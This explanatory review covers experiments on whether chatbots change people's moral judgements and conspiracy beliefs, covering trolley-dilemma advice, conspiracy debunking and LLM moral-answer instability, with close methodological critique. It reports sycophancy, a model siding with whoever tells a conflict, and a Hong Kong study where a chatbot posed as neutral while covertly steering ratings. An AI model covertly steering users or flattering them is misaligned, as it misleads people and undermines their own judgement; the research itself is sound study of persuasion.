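# How chatbots change moral judgements and conspiracy beliefs: the experiments and the dispute over manipulation

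## What the experiments measure and what was believed before them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes replies to what people type. A chatbot is an LLM that people can converse with. Since 2022 researchers have run experiments on whether a short exchange with a chatbot changes people's minds, on subjects that include politics and vaccination. In some of these experiments people judged whether an action was morally right, and in others they judged whether a conspiracy theory was true. Answers to both questions changed, which surprised some psychologists, because two well-known lines of research in their field gave reasons to expect little change.

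### How a chatbot comes to argue for a side

A developer first trains an LLM to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. That text includes arguments for nearly every position people have defended in writing, so the model can argue that the moon landings were faked about as fluently as it can argue that they happened. The developer then trains the model further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, until it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. This later training also produces habits such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

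The operator (whoever runs the chatbot) can give the model instructions before the conversation starts, which the user normally doesn't see. The user's messages come last and also affect the replies, because each reply depends on everything written so far.

Experimenters set up much of each experiment through the instructions they give the chatbot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, told GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to "very effectively persuade" each participant out of a conspiracy theory. They also gave the model the participant's written reasons for believing the theory and a numerical rating of how strong that belief was. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Changing a line or two of such instructions would make the same model argue the opposite case, so each result applies to a particular model under particular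 instructions rather than to chatbots in general.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is a claim that people plotted in secret to bring about an event of public importance. Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, add that the alleged plot is not public knowledge. Their examples include the claims that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and that British intelligence killed Princess Diana.

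A claim can meet this definition and still be true. *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (Hagen, 2022) gives two examples: Watergate, in which President Nixon's White House covered up its links to a burglary, and the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels. In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" usually implies that the claim is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* cites a definition that requires other explanations to be more probable, which would exclude Watergate. Philosophers have mostly preferred a neutral definition, although the simplest version would also cover a surprise party. Some, called "generalists", think that being a conspiracy theory counts against a claim from the start, while "particularists" want to judge each one on its evidence.

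The neutral sense suits the experiments better. When participants name a theory in their own words, some may name a true one, and talking those people out of it would leave them worse informed.

### The shared design

Most of the conspiracy experiments and some of the moral ones follow one pattern. Participants first give a rating. In conspiracy experiments, they often rate their belief in a theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain; in moral experiments, they may rate how acceptable an act is. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to a conversation in which the chatbot argues for or against something, or to a control conversation of about the same length on an unrelated topic. Everyone then gives the rating again, and some research teams ask for it once more weeks later. Some experiments leave out a step, such as the first rating.

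Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, temperament and everything else, so a difference between them afterwards comes from the conversations or from chance. Many teams also preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most favourable.

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a study of people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts without offering any facts. Others reflected on their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot. Belief fell in all of these groups, and no two groups differed significantly. It fell about as much in another group that reflected on ordinary beliefs, such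 as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Without these comparison groups, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with a change that a written prompt also produces. Some of the fall may not be due to reflection either. People selected for giving high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the next time, even without any intervention, because high ratings partly reflect passing moods or mistakes in entering the number.

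An invented example shows how the arithmetic goes. Two hundred people believe some theory at an average of 80. Half of them argue about it with a chatbot and half chat with one about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 68 and the second 78. The chatbot's effect is 10 points, because the gardeners dropped 2 points with nobody arguing against them. To compare this with a study that used a 7-point scale, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their average. If that is 20, the effect size, written d, is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. (A close relative, g, includes a small correction for small samples.)

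The effect size d depends on how much participants' scores vary, because the change is divided by their standard deviation. If the researchers had admitted only people whose scores had a standard deviation of 10, the same 10-point change would give a d of 1. Both conspiracy experiments described so far admitted only believers, which can make an effect size look large beside one from the general public. An average drop of 10 points could mean either that everyone dropped by 10 or that one person in five dropped by 50 and the rest didn't change.

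Random assignment does not remove demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just read several rounds of objections to their own theory has a fair idea of the hoped-for answer when they see the same scale again, while someone who talked about gardening does not. If politeness accounted for 4 of the 10 points in the example, researchers could not tell from the ratings alone. Asking again weeks later helps somewhat, though people may remember what they said and want to be consistent.

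Even when demand effects are ruled out, ratings measure only influence, which is any effect one party has on what another thinks or does. Persuasion is influence through communication that aims to change someone's mind, and rational persuasion does so by giving reasons and evidence the person can weigh. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful or suspect because of how it works, and accounts differ on what makes it so. Any of these could lower a rating from 80 to 68, so the drop alone can't show which one occurred.

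### The view that conspiracy beliefs serve needs

According to the leading psychological account, people turn to conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) sorts their motives into epistemic ones (wanting to understand events and be certain about them), existential ones (wanting safety and control) and social ones (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). On this account, a person who feels powerless after losing a job might find it easier to believe that a few people rigged the economy than that nobody controlled it. In some experiments that fit the account, belief in conspiracy theories rose when people felt unable to control outcomes and fell when researchers affirmed their sense of control.

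Costello and colleagues set out to challenge the further claim that such beliefs resist evidence. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. If a belief supports someone's sense of security or identity, facts don't address the reason they hold it, and they have a motive to ignore those facts. Conspiracy theories also have a built-in defence, because a believer can take missing evidence as a sign of a good cover-up and suspect the debunker of being part of it.

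The step is weaker than it looks, partly because the research Douglas and colleagues reviewed did not show that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs that draw people to them. Reading about conspiracies tended to lower people's sense of control, and Douglas and colleagues suggested that the beliefs may be "more appealing than satisfying". A belief that does little for its holder should be easier to give up, although people do hold on to things that only promise relief. Douglas and colleagues also cautioned that the studies mostly tested students and survey panellists, not the isolated or disadvantaged people whom a conspiracy theory might actually help.

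Later work with much larger samples found that needs matter, but modestly. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Correlations between the motives and conspiracy belief ran from 0.14 to 0.16, so each class of motive accounts for roughly 2 or 3 percent of the variation between people. The links were even weaker in experiments, which can show cause. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) used four yearly surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. People whose needs were less satisfied believed more in conspiracies year after year. Within the same person, a drop in control or belonging came before a small rise in belief, as the theory predicts. Belief also rose slightly after an increase in the sense that life has meaning, which the theory does not obviously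 predict.

Conspiracy beliefs are stable. Albath and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's scores barely changed across seven monthly surveys. This could be because evidence cannot change believers' minds, or because they have seldom met good evidence against their view. Costello and colleagues proposed the second explanation. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, including details that a sceptic has never heard of, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different details, so a standard rebuttal can miss what a given person finds convincing. An LLM can answer the particular points a person raises, which makes the explanation testable. If such answers change believers' minds, that would be strong evidence against the claim that facts cannot, though psychological needs could still help explain why people adopted the belief.

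The results of earlier attempts fit either explanation. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review of 25 studies with 7,179 participants, judged most of the interventions ineffective. Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, later pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples, with 27,996 people, in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*. The average effect was g = 0.16, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.20. In the invented example above, where the standard deviation was 20, that would be a drop of about 3 points out of 100.

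The meta-analysis came out after the 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, but Stasielowicz told Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, that only a handful of experiments had used LLMs, so the average mostly describes other methods. Results varied a lot, and some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs. Checking the specific claims of a theory worked better than teaching general scepticism, and effects were larger when the arguments addressed the same beliefs that the questionnaire measured. Stasielowicz estimated that interventions combining several of these features could have effects above 0.3. These findings give some support to the idea that earlier corrections were too generic, but the expected effect is still fairly small.

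Stasielowicz rated 82 percent of the studies behind these averages as at high risk of bias. Dolan attributes this largely to the difficulty of hiding a study's purpose from people who are reading arguments against a conspiracy theory, which is the demand-effect problem again. Many studies were also too small to detect small effects reliably, which tends to inflate published results, and most measured belief only straight after the intervention. The figure of 0.16 is a rough benchmark for the chatbot experiments, whose designs share some of these faults.

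### The view that moral judgements are intuitions

For moral judgement, the scepticism about argument has a different source. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the siblings used contraception and suffered no such harm. Many end up saying that they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

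Haidt thought that moral judgements usually come from intuition. A moral intuition is a judgement that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without awareness of any steps leading up to it. Moral reasoning is slow and conscious, and generally comes afterwards, when someone has to justify the judgement. They then behave like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the truth. Haidt was arguing against a tradition, associated above all with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which held that people reach moral judgements by reasoning and get better at it as they mature.

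One of the supporting studies gave Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. How much the act bothered them predicted their judgement better than what they said about harm. However, the researchers wrote these taboo stories so that the obvious reason for condemnation would be missing. It is less clear whether the account extends to dilemmas with serious harm on both sides. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative and "not as an established fact".

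In Haidt's model, people rarely reason themselves out of an intuition in private, but other people play a large role in changing their moral views. Another person's argument can work by triggering a new intuition, for instance by getting the listener to imagine being the victim. People can also move towards a verdict just because their friends or allies have reached it. Haidt expected views to change most when at least one side starts without a strong intuition, and very little when both sides start with strong, opposing ones, as in an argument over abortion.

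So a chatbot that shifts moral judgements would not refute Haidt's model. The relevant question for the model is whether the chatbot's reasons cause the shift. If advice without reasons moves people as much as advice with reasons, that looks more like the influence of another's verdict than like reasoning, although it is an open question whether a program can influence people in the way Haidt thought friends do. Haidt also cited evidence that making people search for reasons for their attitudes can change those attitudes temporarily, so a shift in moral judgement recorded minutes after a conversation may not last.

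## ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma

The trolley dilemma is a thought experiment about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both actions kill one person and save five. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their overall consequences, tend to accept both. Followers of Kant object to the push because it uses the stranger merely as a means of stopping the trolley.

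Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several versions of the question "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", starting a new conversation each time. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it. The researchers kept three of each for an experiment.

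Six answers are enough to show that the advice was inconsistent, but too few to show how often it changed sides. They also don't show what caused the inconsistency. The researchers varied the wording of their questions, but even an identical question can get different answers, because chance plays a part in each word a chatbot produces.

### The first experiment

A week later the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents from an online panel and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes. Participants read one version of the dilemma and a screenshot of one of the six answers, then said whether the sacrifice was right. Some saw the answer attributed to ChatGPT, which the researchers introduced as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human". The others saw the same words attributed to a "moral advisor", with no mention of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the answer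 and the label.

In the bridge version, 63 percent of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT advised the sacrifice, and 25 percent when it advised against it. When the advice was attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. In both cases, most participants agreed with the advice they received. Judgements also followed the advice in the switch version, though apparently less strongly.

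Krügel and colleagues concluded that it made almost no difference whether people knew the advice came from a chatbot. The switch version showed no sign of a difference, but in the bridge version the gap between the two groups was 38 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to the advisor. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5 times in 100 (p = 0.054), which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The sample is too small to show whether the chatbot label reduced the influence by about a third or not at all.

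These percentages come from only 767 people, 41 percent of those recruited. At the end, the researchers asked participants who had given the advice and what it had recommended, and excluded everyone who got either answer wrong. They had preregistered this rule, but it can still distort the comparison, because people answered these questions after reading the advice and making their judgement. For example, someone might skim advice that recommends the sacrifice, decide against the push, and then wrongly assume that the advice had agreed with them. Excluding such people removes judgements that went against the advice, which would make it look more influential than it was.

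The rule also selects attentive readers, who were more likely to take in the advice. If the advice had no influence on the other 59 percent, and the rule excluded them equally from every group, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points for the whole sample, which would still be a large effect for one screenshot.

Nobody in the experiment judged the dilemma without advice, so the 38-point difference could come mostly from people persuaded to approve of the push, mostly from people persuaded to oppose it, or from both.

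Participants also only read a record of somebody else's exchange with the chatbot, so the study hardly tested the effect of talking to one. They had not asked for advice and could not reply or ask for the other side. The questions that the researchers quote are about sacrificing one person for five in general and do not mention a bridge. The participants' judgements also had no consequences. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home knows the people involved, can take weeks to decide and has to live with the result. Any of these differences might give a chatbot's opinion less influence, or more if the decision is painful enough.

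### Whether people noticed

Participants also said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80 percent said they would. The researchers used these replies to infer each person's hypothetical unaided judgement, which was the same as the actual judgement for the 80 percent and the opposite for the rest. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, these hypothetical judgements should have been similar across groups if people could discount the advice's influence. Instead, they followed the advice in both dilemmas and under both labels. The effect was clearly smaller than in the actual judgements only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma.

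The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence on its own than it seems. To produce a 38-point gap, the advice must have changed the minds of at least 19 percent of people, averaged over the two groups, and 20 percent of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice. If these had been the same people, everyone would have been right about whether the advice changed their mind, and the hypothetical judgements would have shown no gap. They still showed one, which is the evidence that people misjudged the advice's influence.

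Some participants may have noticed ChatGPT's influence but not wanted to admit it, since people who have just made a moral judgement have a reason to claim it as their own. Participants more readily saw the influence in others. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79 percent said they were more ethical than the others.

### Removing the arguments

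The reasons ChatGPT gave with its verdict might have been what moved people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a test of this, run in May 2023 with only the bridge version. The test used two of the original answers, one on each side, in which one sentence gave the recommendation and the rest argued for it. Some participants saw the whole answer and others saw only the recommendation. As before, the label named either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and the analysis covered only people who could identify both the advisor and the advice, this time 1,269.

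The table gives the percentage in each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment and advice | Advised to sacrifice | Advised not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, ChatGPT, with arguments | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| December 2022, moral advisor, with arguments | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, with arguments | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, without arguments | 77 | 23 | 54 |
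| May 2023, moral advisor, with arguments | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| May 2023, moral advisor, without arguments | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The groups that saw arguments had results similar to those in the first study, which is reassuring given how few people that study analysed. A recommendation without arguments worked just as well. None of the differences between advice with and without arguments was statistically significant, and ChatGPT's advice was, if anything, slightly more influential without them. A real difference can fail to reach significance, but a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests, at 95 percent confidence, that the arguments widened ChatGPT's gap by no more than about 3 points.

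On Haidt's account of moral judgement, this finding looks like the influence of another's verdict rather than of reasoning. But it covers only the arguments ChatGPT gave, which Krügel and colleagues called well phrased but not particularly deep. Removing a familiar argument, such as that five lives are more than one, may make little difference because anyone who has just read the dilemma can supply it themselves. A believer in a conspiracy theory, by contrast, can be shown facts they had never heard of.

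### Relief and other explanations

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice given without reasons because choosing between two bad options is distressing. In their view, people gladly take any advice that gets them out of the dilemma, and if they want reasons, they find them afterwards to justify having followed it.

Support for this comes from two ratings that participants gave after their judgement, each on a scale from 0 to 6. Among people who had followed advice with arguments, those who believed it came from ChatGPT gave their advisor less moral authority than the others did (2.79 against 3.19) but found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers infer that these people had no respectable authority to point to, so they compensated by persuading themselves that the advice was convincing.

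Ratings from followers alone are hard to interpret, since the people who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a moral advisor. Across all participants the difference in plausibility was much smaller, 3.95 against 3.76. The researchers also argue that people can't have followed ChatGPT's advice because they found it more plausible, since random assignment would have had to fail. But even if random assignment worked, the label itself could make a passable answer seem more impressive, if people expect little of a chatbot. A simpler result supports their case better. The arguments made the advice more plausible, but people were no more likely to follow it.

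An experiment in Japan is evidence against the relief explanation, which predicts that advice should work at least as well on the bridge, where the choice is more upsetting, as at the switch. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) first asked 111 people for their judgement without advice. Of these, 50.5 percent approved of diverting the train and 22.5 percent approved of the push. Other participants then read advice written by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, under ChatGPT's name or an expert's. The advice shifted judgements about the switch but had no detectable effect on judgements about the push. With roughly 113 people in each group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap as wide as the American one.

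So the Japanese participants followed the advice where opinion was evenly split and ignored it where most people objected to the act. Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on judgements based on strong negative feelings, perhaps especially in Japan. That would not explain why Americans were so easily swayed, since most of them also dislike the push. Part of the difference may come from the exclusions, because Ikeda analysed everyone, including people who may not have taken in the advice. Ikeda's unadvised group can also help interpret the American results, but with some caution, because its members answered several other questions in the same sitting. If Americans without advice approve of the push about as rarely as that group did, then nearly all the change in the two earlier experiments came from people who were persuaded to approve of it.

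Some of Ikeda's advice also worked on choices that involve no moral dilemma, such as whether to take 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year, so relief at escaping a choice between two evils can't be the whole explanation. Relief is consistent with two other findings, that people who reported trouble making decisions were somewhat more likely to change their answer after advice and that their trust in AI made no difference. But Ikeda counted a change whenever someone's answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice, and the American results are a good reason to distrust such statements.

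Participants may also have taken the advice as a hint about the expected answer, or as a reasonable default in a five-minute survey where nothing was at stake. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early version of the first paper, reproduces the questionnaire, which shows the advice and the question about the dilemma on the same screen. Either interpretation would explain why advice without an argument worked as well as advice with one. The data can't separate this demand effect from relief. Repeating the question later without warning would help, as would giving participants something to lose by their choice.

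### How consistent the advice is now

ChatGPT later began to recognise the trolley dilemma and, as Krügel and colleagues note in their follow-up, stopped advising for or against the sacrifice. Whether it holds back depends on how people ask. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each version of the dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024 and demanded a yes or no. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 41.5 percent of its replies, rejected it in 30.7 percent and gave no clear answer in the rest. The other model, o1-mini, which works through a problem before it replies, said yes 99.2 percent of the time. In the bridge version, GPT-4o never recommended the push, while o1-mini did so in 40.1 percent of replies. These figures come from a single wording of each question, but a user who switched between the models could get different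 moral advice without realising that more than speed or quality had changed. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* also describes models that declined to choose because they were AIs, then chose when the researchers asked again.

Chatbots' yes-or-no advice can also depend on how the question is worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most models leaned towards "no" whatever the question, so their advice flipped when the researchers reversed the wording. People answering the same dilemmas showed no such lean. The researchers compared models with and without the later training that turns them into chatbots, and the lean appeared to come from that training. Cheung told 404 Media that one would probably not take advice uncritically from a friend who kept contradicting themselves. But someone who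 asks a chatbot only once, in one wording, can't notice its contradictions as they would a friend's over time.

Newer models still have versions of this problem. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements about what a person should or should not do. In one case, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. Commercial models from US companies agreed 40 percent of the time that he should rob it, but 98 percent of the time they disagreed that he should *not*. The real difference is probably smaller, because human readers who checked a sample from all the dilemmas found that 38 percent of apparent endorsements were not genuine. GPT-5.1 was among the most consistent models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent of the commercial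 ones.

Even the order of the options can change a model's answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for many pairs, and then swapped the order within each pair. The swap changed the models' ranking of the wrongs in 26 of 30 sets. GPT-5.2 was least affected, with half of its sets unchanged. The researchers took each answer from the first word the model would produce, so they tested only answers given without reasoning. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers of earlier models.

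Much of this instability seems to come from the answer format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asking about 1.35 million questions. The form of the question biased every model's answers to some degree. But when Huang asked most of the models to state a decision in their own words, 97.5 percent of the replies committed to a side, and the decisions correlated strongly with the same models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Recent models therefore have fairly steady leanings on well-known dilemmas, which a one-word answer can misrepresent. That is good for people who want consistent advice, but it also means that a popular chatbot may push a great many people in the same direction, whereas the ChatGPT of 2022 pushed some people one way and some the other.

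Everyday quarrels are less familiar than the trolley dilemma, and how people tell them can affect a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about the same share as asking again without edits. Retelling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. When the researchers supplied an unedited post with no instruction to judge it, 21 percent of the replies gave no verdict.

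Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models and found that newer ones mostly keep to moral rules, whereas models from 2023 were more undecided. Nearly all the models became more likely to break a rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, when the researchers spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced strangers with the user's family. People in a small survey shifted too. Some shifts are defensible, since few people would want advice about a kidnapping to stay exactly the same when the hostage is their child.

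Steady advice can also be bad. *Consistency Is Not Validity (2026)* describes a model that became more decisive after training on moral argument. When it was told the same conflict from each side, it sided with the teller both times in 45.3 percent of test cases before the training and 44.0 percent afterwards.

### Disclosure and literacy

Krügel and colleagues considered three remedies for the influence they had found. The most direct is for chatbots to decline to give moral advice, or at least to set out the arguments on both sides with a warning. The researchers noted that a developer can train a chatbot to recognise a trolley dilemma, but moral questions also arise in ordinary requests about work or family, where neither the chatbot nor the user may recognise them. In the follow-up they added that a chatbot that declined every request involving a moral question would be fairly useless.

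Disclosure, the rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, did little to reduce the influence of the advice in these experiments. Earlier work by the same researchers had a similar result. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises three experiments with about 1,600 people on a conflict between friendship and duty. In one of them, participants learned that an algorithm based its advice on the judgements of convicted criminals, and they followed it about as much as advice from an impartial human. The researchers still want disclosure but think it is insufficient. There are reasons to tell people that they are talking to a machine even if it doesn't change their judgement.

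The papers also propose educating users. The first recommends digital literacy, meaning an understanding of what chatbots can't do and habits such as asking for the opposing arguments. The follow-up adds ethical literacy, because the researchers think people with firm moral convictions would have less need of a way out of the dilemma. Neither experiment tested these proposals, and the follow-up gives some grounds for doubting that digital literacy would help. Its participants followed ChatGPT's advice about as often as the human advisor's, even though they rated ChatGPT a lesser moral authority. If arguments didn't make the advice more influential, it is also unclear how much asking for counterarguments would weaken it, although a second answer with the opposite verdict might at least show users how little the first had settled. The evidence for ethical literacy is a little stronger, since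 Ikeda's participants resisted advice on the bridge dilemma, where most people already disapproved of the act. But most Americans disapprove of it too, and a sentence or two from a chatbot changed many American participants' answers.

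## Chatbots instructed to change moral judgements

In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, participants read a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice and could not reply to it. Three papers from 2026 report experiments that were closer to a real argument. Teams in Hong Kong and Cambridge each had people discuss moral cases with chatbots that favoured one side, and a team in Japan showed people ChatGPT's objections to judgements they had just made. The Hong Kong and Cambridge teams also asked their questions again two weeks later to see whether any change had lasted.

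### One scenario from start to finish

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 people, with an average age of 23, who had answered advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. Each person judged eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. The researchers chose cases that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale on average, so that ratings could move in either direction.

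When a participant reaches the case about the manager, she has 13 seconds to rate how immoral his act is, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment he deserves. A chat window then opens with Doubao, an LLM from the Chinese company ByteDance. She holds down a key and speaks in Chinese, and the chatbot replies in writing. The experimenter has claimed not to understand Chinese, so she needn't worry about being overheard.

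The chatbot has her rating and a rule she doesn't know about. It should try to lower a rating above 5 and raise one below 5. If the rating is 5, it picks a direction at random. The researchers' instructions describe the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbid it to reveal which way it is pushing. To lower a rating, it should bring up things such as the pressure the person was under, what they didn't know and whether the harm can be undone, mostly by asking questions. To give an invented example, it might ask whether the manager knew how badly his relative was doing, and whether the promotion would seem as bad if he reversed it a month later. If she had given the act a 3, it might have asked about the colleague who deserved the job.

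After five minutes she rates the immorality and the punishment again, and also how likeable and convincing she found the chatbot. Four of the eight rounds, in random order, are controls. In these she rates a case in the same way, but the chatbot only makes small talk, for instance about whether she prefers dogs or cats. Two weeks later she receives a link and rates all eight cases again, as 47 of the 53 participants did.

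### How far the ratings moved

The table gives average immorality ratings for 26 of the people who came back. The other 21 had rated every case they discussed 5 or higher, so they had no low ratings to track.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
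| Made small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot favoured. Among all 47, ratings of the cases where it argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

The immediate shifts were about 1.3 points on the nine-point scale toward stricter judgements and 0.4 toward more lenient ones. Teng and colleagues report these as effect sizes of d = 1.58 and 0.74, which would be very large for five minutes of conversation. Dividing each change by the spread of individual ratings, as in the invented gardening example, gives only about 0.95 and 0.45. Even these figures are inflated, because sorting the cases into low and high ones narrows the spread.

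The sorting creates a second difficulty, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way even without persuasion. The control average in the table can't show this drift because it mixes high and low ratings, whose opposite movements would cancel out. The researchers therefore also split the control cases by their first rating. Neither the high nor the low control ratings moved significantly over the few minutes of a round, and the ratings of the discussed cases moved more than either. The difference was fairly clear for the stricter direction (p = 0.008) and only just significant for the more lenient one (p = 0.045).

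The conversations changed ratings, but it is less certain that the chatbot's slant caused the change, because nobody discussed the case in the control rounds. Thinking aloud about the manager for five minutes might soften an extreme rating even if the chatbot took no side. The researchers could have tested this with a chatbot that discussed the case neutrally, or with one that urged people who were already strict to become even stricter.

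### Whether the effect grew

Ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation, for either stricter or more lenient judgements. The researchers nevertheless reported that the effect sizes rose over that period, to 2.07 for stricter judgements (2.27 in the body of the paper) and 1.04 for more lenient ones. Calculated from the spread of ratings, the stricter effect stayed at about 0.95 and the more lenient one went from 0.45 to about 0.53.

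The control cases give a stronger reason for doubt. Over the two weeks, people also became more lenient about the control cases they had first rated above 5, although nobody had argued about them. Ratings of the discussed cases held roughly steady, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between discussed and undiscussed cases narrowed, so less of the shift towards leniency can be credited to the chatbot. For shifts towards stricter judgements, the comparison included only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

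The sample was small, but each participant served as their own comparison. This removes the differences between strict and easy-going people, so a small group can reveal more than it otherwise could. However, the researchers chose the sample size with large effects in mind, and small studies tend to overstate modest ones. Participants also went through eight rounds and answered the same rating question after each chat, which gave them several chances to work out what the experiment was about.

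Teng and colleagues also contrast their result with earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within three days, and they suggest that AI may persuade more durably than humans do. But their study didn't test human persuaders, and learning what other people think is very different from discussing one's reasons for five minutes, so the difference in durability may have little to do with AI.

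### Changing sides on the trolley dilemma

In Hong Kong the average ratings moved towards the midpoint without crossing it, but these averages do not show how many people reversed their verdict. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, counted such reversals in Japan among 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28. Participants judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma on a six-point scale with no neutral option. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read the text aloud and judged again.

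Across both age groups, about 32 percent of participants changed sides on the switch dilemma and 37 percent on the bridge dilemma. The figures were 39 and 41 percent among the older adults and 23 and 32 percent among the students, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The older adults' ratings did move significantly further than the students' on the switch dilemma. Because the scale had no midpoint, a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as changing sides.

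The experiment had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so it can't show that ChatGPT had any special power to persuade, as the researchers acknowledge. It also had no group that judged twice without seeing a rebuttal, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the arguments. When people are asked about these dilemmas again after about a week, roughly one in seven switches sides, though presumably fewer would within one sitting. An experimenter who repeats someone's answer, shows them a rebuttal and asks again is also applying some pressure. Afterwards the researchers told participants that the AI had not found their judgement to be wrong, which suggests they realised the procedure might give that impression.

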